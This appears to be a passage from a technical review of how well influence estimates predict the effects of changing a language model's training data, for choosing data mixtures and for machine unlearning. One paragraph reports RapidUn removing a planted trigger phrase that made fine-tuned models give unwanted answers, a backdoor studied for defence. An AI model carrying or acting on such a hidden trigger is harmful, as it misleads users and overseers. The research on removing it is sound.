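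Wang, Liu and colleagues (*TiKMiX*, 2025) used influence estimates to choose how much text a language model should train on from each of 26 domains, or broad categories of web text. Their measure, Group Influence, is the first-order estimate for a whole group, so it equals the sum of the individual scores. They propose it as an alternative to adding up those scores, which they argue misses interactions between examples, but its only advantage is that it takes less computation.

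Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether the influences of domains add up, using 254 mixtures generated by randomly scaling each domain's share by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They drew 100 million tokens from each mixture, estimated the sample's influence, and compared it with the weighted sum of the separate domains' influences. The Pearson correlations between the two were 0.845, 0.848 and 0.931 on three benchmarks. They conclude that the outcome of mixing data is highly predictable and close to linear.

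However, both sides of this comparison are estimates, and no model trained on any of the 254 mixtures. Let wₖ be the share of domain k and ḡₖ its average gradient. Apart from sampling error, the average gradient of the mixture is Σ wₖḡₖ, where the sum runs over the domains. With the sign convention for adding data, the estimated influence per example is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ wₖḡₖ = Σ wₖ (−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ḡₖ)

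The right-hand side is the weighted sum of the domains' influences. The two quantities are equal by definition, so the test could not have detected an interaction between domains, however strong. The correlations are below 1 because of sampling noise and numerical approximations.

In a separate experiment, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on ten data mixtures, using 500 billion tokens for each. The correlation between total estimated influence and average benchmark score was 0.789. With only ten mixtures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95. This is evidence that the estimates help to rank mixtures, but a correlation of that size is compatible with many kinds of interaction between domains.

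The estimates were also useful for choosing data. At one billion parameters, a model trained on mixtures chosen by directly maximizing influence averaged 45.5 on nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9 for the earlier method RegMix. At seven billion parameters, the averages were 56.0 and 55.3 on eight of those benchmarks.

The preferred domains changed during training and differed between the two model sizes. A domain's score at one checkpoint therefore describes the benefit of adding a little more of that text at that point in training.

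An estimation method that changes the parameters substantially could, in principle, capture interactions among training examples. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes one such method, UnTrac, which trains the model to unlearn one dataset and measures how performance on a test set changes. A faster variant unlearns the test set and measures how performance on each training dataset changes. In the paper's experiments, both were more accurate than earlier methods, though the faster one was sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Like most influence estimates, UnTrac starts from a model that has already learned from the dataset.

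### Interactions between domains in pretraining

The sum of the separate effects can be too small or too large, depending on how the domains interact. The table gives two invented examples in which a developer considers removing domains A and B.

| | Redundant domains | Complementary domains |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loss without A | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Loss without B | 1.05 | 1.15 |
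| Loss without either | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Sum of the separate rises | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Actual rise from removing both | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Redundant domains behave like the identical examples in the topic model, so adding their separate effects underestimates the effect of removing both. Complementary domains provide some of their benefit only when the model is trained on both. Removing either one loses this shared benefit, so adding the separate effects counts it twice.

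Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked for such interactions in 52 openly available language models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They sorted the training data into eight domains and related each model's mixture to its results on 11 benchmarks. Their starting point was a standard scaling law,

loss = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Their first extension lets each domain change the exponent β, which determines how quickly more data reduces the loss. Their second adds a term for each pair of domains that vanishes if either domain is missing.

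Code had the clearest positive interactions, with science and with math, and math and books had the clearest negative one. Topical similarity did not explain the pattern. By one measure of text similarity, code and math scored 0.31, while web text and books scored 0.50 but showed no interaction.

These findings are evidence against simple additivity, but the evidence for the pairwise interactions is fairly weak. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the scaling law explained 41% of the variance without any information about domains, and 92% when each domain could change the exponent. Adding the pairwise terms raised the median variance explained across benchmarks only from 90.6% to 91.2%.

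The data are also observational, and the models' training mixtures are not very diverse. Two combinations of domains account for 95% of the variation between mixtures, even though the eight domains form 28 possible pairs. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as associations. But one interaction, between question-and-answer text and web text, was similarly strong when they used only the 30 models from DataDecide, a project that varied the training data deliberately.

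They also trained new models with 30 million and 150 million parameters on mixtures that their scaling law predicted would be the best or worst for a benchmark. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. But one predicted best mixture did worse than an equal mixture of all domains, and one predicted worst mixture did better than the equal mixture. The predictions used only the effects of individual domains, so the experiment did not test interactions between domains.

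Under this scaling law, the effects of removing domains are not additive, even without interactions between them. Each domain multiplies the part of the loss that depends on data, so the effect of removing one depends on how much the others have already reduced that part. The effect also depends on how long the model trains. For HumanEval, the exponent was 0.45 with the full dataset and 0.18 without code. If those exponents hold, training on ten times as much data multiplies the ratio between the two models' data-dependent losses by 10^0.27, or about 1.9. Small training runs could therefore lead to a large underestimate of the effect of removing code from a larger run.

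The pairwise term also suggests why modest changes to a mixture may reveal little about a full deletion, since it depends on the logarithm of the number of tokens in the scarcer domain. Halving that domain from one billion to 500 million tokens reduces the term by only about 3%, but removing the domain eliminates it. Hamidieh and colleagues assumed this logarithmic form rather than measuring it. If it is roughly right, even real training runs on mixtures like those in the TiKMiX test would barely show the interaction, because no domain's share was cut by more than half before the shares were adjusted to total 100%.

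Testing directly whether the effects of removing code and math are additive would require four models: one trained on everything, one without code, one without math, and one without either. DataDecide's ablations include a dataset without code and another without code or math, but Hamidieh and colleagues list none that leaves out only math.

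## Using influence estimates to delete a topic or corpus

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on a forget set. Retraining without that set does this exactly. An influence estimate predicts the parameters that retraining would produce, so it seems it could replace retraining with less compute. Deletion requires more accuracy than ranking documents or choosing a data mixture, because the predicted parameters are used as the new model.

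### From a prediction to an edit

To delete a forget set in one step, a developer adds the estimated parameter change, H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ, to the trained parameters. Any part of the forget set's effect that the estimate misses stays in the model. In the 99-example topic model, the estimated change is −0.0099, so the edited weight is 0.9801, whereas retraining without the forget set gives 0.

One remedy is to split the job into many small removals and recompute the derivative before each one. The developer can either refit the model to the remaining data before each removal, or continue from the edited weight and update the curvature. The table compares the sum of the predicted changes with the actual change of −0.99.

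| Number of removals | With refitting | Without refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all 99 examples at once) | 1% | 1% |
| 99 (one example each) | 64% | 50% |
| 990 (a tenth of an example's weight each) | 95% | 91% |

With refitting, the estimated changes for the 99 single removals add up to −0.635. Much of the error comes from the last few examples. When only one is left, the refitted weight is 0.5, and removing that example lowers the weight by 0.5, but the derivative predicts a fall of 0.25. Refitting is a form of retraining, so only the procedure in the last column would save a developer any work. That procedure leaves the weight at 0.495 after 99 removals.

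Even updating the curvature is slow in a language model. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* that fitting the full EK-FAC approximation took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning they wanted to undo. Repeating that calculation 99 times would take far longer than retraining.

### What common forget sets leave in the training data

The most widely used test for language models is TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, give the size of the full set as 200 authors with 20 questions each, so the standard forget sets are small:

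| Forget set | Authors removed | Questions removed | Authors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 1% | 2 | 40 | 198 |
| TOFU 5% | 10 | 200 | 190 |
| TOFU 10% | 20 | 400 | 180 |

These percentages refer to the fine-tuning data, which is a tiny part of everything the model trained on. They also don't show that deletion affects the model's answering style and its facts differently. Hundreds or thousands of questions in the same style remain, so the model still learns how to answer questions about authors. But nothing else in the training data mentions the removed authors, so deleting 1% of the questions removes all the support for certain facts. In that respect, each author resembles a very small version of the topic model.

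MUSE, another common benchmark, uses news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The news articles to be forgotten are selected at random from a larger collection, so other reports on the same events can remain. The forget set for books contains the novels, but the retained data include a fan wiki about the same characters and plots. A model retrained without the novels would still learn a good deal about Harry Potter from the wiki.

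A topic in pretraining data is much larger and has no clear boundary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before training several models. Their strongest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. It kept biology texts with too few blocked terms to trigger it, and these may still support some of the same knowledge.

### Whether larger forget sets are harder

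Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated TOFU into several languages and compared seven unlearning methods, none based on influence functions. They conclude that unlearning gets steadily harder as the forget set grows, but part of this trend comes from how they measure difficulty.

Forget Quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the edited model and a reference model prefer the right answer over similar wrong ones on every question in the forget set. Lizzo and Heck describe the reference as the original model, but the original model scores close to zero, so the reference must be a model retrained without the forget set. A value near 1 means the test found no difference between the edited and retrained models.

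A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference, so the table gives the reported p-values for Llama 3 with the largest gap between the two distributions in brackets. This gap can range from 0 to 1 and is calculated from the p-value using the standard large-sample formula. NPO fine-tunes the model to make the original answers less likely. UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck's own method, removes selected directions from the weights.

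| Method | 1% (40 questions) | 5% (200 questions) | 10% (400 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.001 (0.43) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ (0.42) | 2 × 10⁻²¹ (0.35) |
| NPO | 0.79 (0.15) | 0.63 (0.07) | 0.03 (0.10) |
| UNLEARN | 0.30 (0.22) | 0.32 (0.10) | 0.26 (0.07) |

The untouched model's p-value falls by 18 orders of magnitude, although its gap to the retrained model shrinks slightly. NPO's gap is also smaller at 10% than at 1%, even though it seems to fail at 10%. Damage to the rest of the model is better evidence that larger sets are harder to remove. NPO's general usefulness score fell from 0.46 at 1% to 0.23 at 5% and 10%. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, scored 0.61 at 1% and zero at 5% and 10%.

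Larger sets also cause problems in other experiments, but not always the same ones. With the method in *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), a score for remaining knowledge stayed at or below 1 for up to 200 facts from one dataset, then rose to 3.3 for 500 facts and 6.7 for 1,000. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. There, raising the forget set from 5% to 20% of the data instead made forgetting more effective but did more damage to retained knowledge, especially in the smaller of two models. These experiments vary the number of examples rather than the amount of similar data left behind, which matters more in the topic model.

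### One-step edits compared with retraining

McKinney and colleagues come closest to a direct test of influence-based deletion in a language model. Their method, K-FADE, edits the parameters as follows:

θ_edited = θ + α G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

Here g is the average gradient on the forget set, and G is an approximation of the Gauss-Newton Hessian with a little damping. G is fitted only to the data to be kept, which makes the edit closer to a Newton step than to a first-order influence estimate. Including the forget set when fitting G generally did more damage to the model's other behavior.

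They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU, applied one such step, and compared the result with a model retrained without the forget set. ROUGE measures how closely a model's answers match the reference answers. SimNPO is a strong method that fine-tunes on the forget set.

| Forget set and model | Forget Quality | ROUGE, removed authors | ROUGE, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, retrained | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
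| 5%, K-FADE | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 5%, SimNPO | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 10%, retrained | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| 10%, K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 10%, SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

One K-FADE step nearly reproduces retraining, as measured by Forget Quality. With scores converted into gaps as before, K-FADE is clearly ahead of SimNPO only at 10%, where its gap is about 0.04 and SimNPO's is about 0.11. In the other comparison, the gaps are about 0.06 and 0.07.

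In the other columns, the retrained models answer questions about the retained authors almost perfectly, while the edited models lose much of that knowledge. When asked about the genre of one removed author, the retrained model gave a fluent wrong answer, but the edited model repeated her first name over and over. An edit can match retraining on one summary of the outputs and still produce a noticeably different model.

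The experiment also tests only the direction of the predicted change. Dividing by the square root discards the predicted size, and the developer has to choose α. McKinney and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the one that gave the largest product of Forget Quality and general usefulness. Calculating Forget Quality requires a retrained model, which a developer would not have in practice.

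Choosing the step size this way can hide a very large error. In the topic model, multiplying the first-order step by 100 gives exactly the right weight, so a search over step sizes could produce a perfect edit from a nearly useless prediction. But the same multiplier doesn't work for every topic. If the developer also deletes a second topic with 49 examples and the same penalty, the estimated change in its weight is −0.0196 and the actual change is −0.98, so it needs a multiplier of 50. Multiplying both estimates by 100 would move the second weight from 0.98 to −0.98.

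K-FADE avoids this problem in principle by using only the remaining curvature. In the example, the remaining curvature is 1 for both topics, and a single step corrects both weights. But that curvature comes entirely from the penalty, so any damping added to it changes how much of the topic the edit removes.

Small remaining curvature can also make a step far too large. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) tested two standard versions of the Newton update on a small classifier of clothing images, as baselines for an improved method. When used to delete random images, they left accuracy on the retained data at about 9% to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, compared with 87% after retraining. Dividing by very small curvatures probably caused enormous changes in the flattest directions.

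The TOFU results show that a well-chosen update direction can work for removing a few hundred fine-tuning examples, but not whether the predicted step is the right size. Neither experiment removed a coherent topic from pretraining data.

### Fine-tuning toward predicted outputs

A developer can also use influence estimates to predict the outputs of a model retrained without the deleted data, then fine-tune the existing model to match them. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) developed this method to solve the "missing targets" problem. Gradient ascent raises the loss on a forgotten example but gives no indication of when to stop. It should stop at the loss a retrained model would have, which differs from example to example. If many similar examples remain in the training data, the loss may hardly need to rise.

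*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) uses a simpler stopping rule for language models. Unlearning stops once, at a large enough share of positions in the forget set, the original next word is no longer much more likely than the closest alternatives. This rule needs no attribution, but it assumes that a retrained model would be uncertain at those positions. That is not always true, because a model could complete many sentences of a news article it had never seen.

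Georgiev and colleagues first tested whether a model could unlearn the forget set by fine-tuning on the correct outputs. They took image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on part of ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on the forget set and a small sample of the retained data to match the outputs of models actually trained without the forget set. This came close to full retraining with less than 5% of the computation, whereas partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set.

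They then replaced the real outputs with predictions. To predict the retrained model's output on an image, they subtracted the estimated effects of all the examples in the forget set from the existing model's output. They estimated these effects by training 20,000 models on random halves of the data and fitting a linear regression. For each image, they then compared the distribution of outputs across 100 unlearned models with the distribution across 100 retrained ones. The results were nearly as good as with the real outputs.

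Good unlearning did not require extremely accurate attribution. As Georgiev and colleagues increased the number of models behind the regression from 1,000 to 40,000, its linear datamodeling score (LDS) kept rising, but the quality of unlearning leveled off. Even estimates from TRAK, an approximate influence method, led to better unlearning than earlier methods did, with a thousandth of the computation for attribution, though the unlearning was less accurate than with the regression.

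To be accurate for coherent groups, the predictions had to include each removed example's effect on the model's outputs for the other removed examples. When Georgiev and colleagues counted only each example's effect on the model's output for that same example, the predictions were still good for random forget sets but clearly worse for coherent ones. The full version still sums the individual effects, so it does not model the interactions that cause additive estimates to fail.

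The method worked without them, probably because the forget sets were small. For CIFAR-10, each set contained between 10 and 500 of the 50,000 training images. The coherent sets were groups such as dogs facing the same way, so removing one left thousands of other dogs in the training set.

The same procedure fails in the topic model. A regression on random halves of 9,900 training examples gives each of the 99 topic examples an effect of about 0.0004. The predicted weight after removing all 99 is therefore about 0.95, so fine-tuning that matches this target perfectly leaves the topic almost intact. For small removals, the regression overestimates the effect. It predicts a change of 0.0040 for ten examples, while the actual change is 0.0011, because each example matters more in a model trained on half of the data. This may be why Georgiev and colleagues got slightly better results after scaling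 their estimated effects down by about 10%.

The method would also be difficult to extend to language models, because Georgiev and colleagues predict a separate output for each class, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens at every position.

### Uses that tolerate errors of scale

Influence estimates can guide unlearning without determining how much the model changes. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses them to weight each example during fine-tuning, which raises the loss on a small forget set and lowers it on a small sample of data to keep.

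Zhao and colleagues give an example in the forget set more weight if its estimated influence is high on the rest of the forget set and low on the retained sample. They convert these scores to weights by subtracting the median, dividing by a measure of the typical distance from the median, taking the exponential within fixed limits, and rescaling the results to average 1. If every influence estimate is 100 times too small, the median and the typical distance shrink by the same factor, so the weights barely change. Errors that differ between examples do change the weights, but the limits keep any single example from dominating.

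The RapidUn paper tested its method on models fine-tuned on instruction data in which about 10% of the examples contained a trigger phrase and an irrelevant science-fiction answer. With Llama-3-8B, RapidUn suppressed the unwanted answers better than three other methods while largely preserving normal behavior. On the larger of two datasets, RapidUn was 77 times as fast as retraining on clean data.

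This success is weak evidence that the estimates accurately predict the effect of retraining, because a separate setting controls how strongly the method forgets. The 99 identical examples in the topic model would all get the same score, and so the same weight. Fine-tuning could still erase the topic, but the influence estimates would have contributed nothing.

The possible uses of influence estimates in deletion thus have quite different requirements:

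| Use | What the estimate must get right | If every estimate is 100 times too small |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing documents to remove before retraining | The order of the documents | No effect |
| Weighting examples during fine-tuning | Relative differences between examples | Almost no effect |
| Fine-tuning toward predicted outputs | The size of the change in each output | Most of the topic stays |
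| Editing the parameters in one step | The size and direction of the change | Most of the topic stays |

### Small requests and later repairs

Influence-based deletion is most promising for small, scattered requests, such as removing a few people's records from a large dataset. Plenty of similar data usually remains, so the curvature hardly changes and the first-order estimate is close to exact. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), a first-order update removed an unwanted sequence that a text-generation model had memorized. The model's quality dropped only slightly when the update corrected fewer than 1,000 points.

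A long series of deletion requests can work if the developer updates the curvature each time. Suppose 99 people each own one example in the topic model and ask for its deletion one after another. After 50 requests with no refitting, the total change is within 2% of the change retraining would produce, and after 90 it is 91% of that change. The error becomes serious in the last few requests, when almost nothing else supports the topic. A developer could therefore use edits for routine requests and retrain periodically, before too many related deletions accumulate.

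Further training can repair some of an edit's errors, which supports the argument that the edit only has to be a good starting point. It can repair accidental damage to retained knowledge, because the remaining data push the affected parameters back toward their proper values. It is much less effective at removing what remains of the deleted topic. In the topic model, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 reaches half of the final weight in about seven steps. After the removal, only the penalty pulls the weight toward zero, and halving it takes 693 steps at the same learning rate.

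Georgiev and colleagues found the same obstacle in a linear regression with 100 examples and 400 parameters. When they removed five examples, less than 0.01% of the parameter change that retraining would produce lay in directions that the remaining examples constrain, so ordinary training on those examples made slow progress. Matching the correct outputs on the removed examples was much faster when the penalty was moderate. Fine-tuning can therefore delete examples efficiently if it has good targets for them, but those targets again have to come from retraining or an accurate estimate.

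### Finding every text that supports a topic

Even an exact method deletes only what is in the forget set. In the topic model, if a developer finds only 98 of the 99 examples, retraining without them still leaves about half of the weight.

Kim and colleagues tested incomplete lists with TOFU. They fine-tuned a model on ten facts about each of 20 authors and then used gradient ascent to delete five of them. The table shows the average probability that the model assigned to the correct answers.

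| Facts | Before | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Facts on the deletion list | 0.995 | 0.312 |
| Other facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 |

The deletion reduced the model's recall of unlisted facts about the targeted authors hardly more than its recall of facts about everyone else, so the effect did not spread from one fact about a person to another.

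Adding examples to the list of data to forget can make the result worse. When Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability for other authors fell to 0.412 instead of 0.658. They explain this with a first-order estimate, the inner product between the gradients of two sets of examples. The gradients for the unknown facts overlapped far more with those for the retained data, so forgetting these facts did more damage.

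A model may also be able to work out a deleted fact from related ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) compares the deletion of single facts with the deletion of the surrounding facts that support them. For forget sets of 50 to 100 facts, methods looked considerably more effective when judged on single facts than on supporting facts, as long as the model's general abilities stayed intact. With larger sets, the difference narrowed, but general abilities declined more.

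*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) shows that the choice of facts matters even when their number is fixed. It compares a list built only around the target facts with one that also includes selected supporting facts, each with 236 examples. With all five unlearning methods, the second list raised a score for effective forgetting by 0.033 to 0.167 but also reduced accuracy on nearby knowledge.

Influence estimates could help to find supporting texts, but redundant sources can mask one another's influence. A developer who used the estimates both to list the texts and to carry out the deletion could therefore make the same error twice.

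### Models trained without the topic

To test whether influence estimates can be used to delete a topic, researchers need a model trained with the topic and a comparable one trained without it. O'Brien and colleagues have released such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained first on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion that included more specialized material. The strongest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, including 9.36% of the documents in the second stage. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models knew much less about the topic, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

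They also tried to teach the topic back to the filtered models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. McKinney and colleagues ran a similar test on an existing seven-billion-parameter model after using K-FADE to suppress its knowledge of the same subject. K-FADE had reduced the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 64% to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but 200 steps of fine-tuning on related documents restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The two experiments used different models and training settings, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can score almost as low on a topic as one that never learned it and still retain most of the underlying knowledge.

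O'Brien and colleagues suggest their models as a testbed for unlearning methods. A test of influence estimates would use the documents that the filter removed as the forget set. The estimate could predict how much removing them would raise the loss on questions about the topic, and the difference in loss between the released filtered and unfiltered models would give the actual rise. The same comparison on general biology questions would show whether the estimate also predicts side effects. Researchers could then apply the predicted weight change to the unfiltered model, without rescaling the change, and measure how quickly the topic returns under fine-tuning.

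The filtered models repeated part of the remaining data to reach the same number of tokens, so the influence estimate would have to add the effect of those repetitions as well as subtract the effect of the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues also made the filter deliberately broad, so many of the removed documents probably have little to do with biological threats. Training another model without a random 8.42% of the documents would help separate the effect of losing the topic from the effect of losing that much text.
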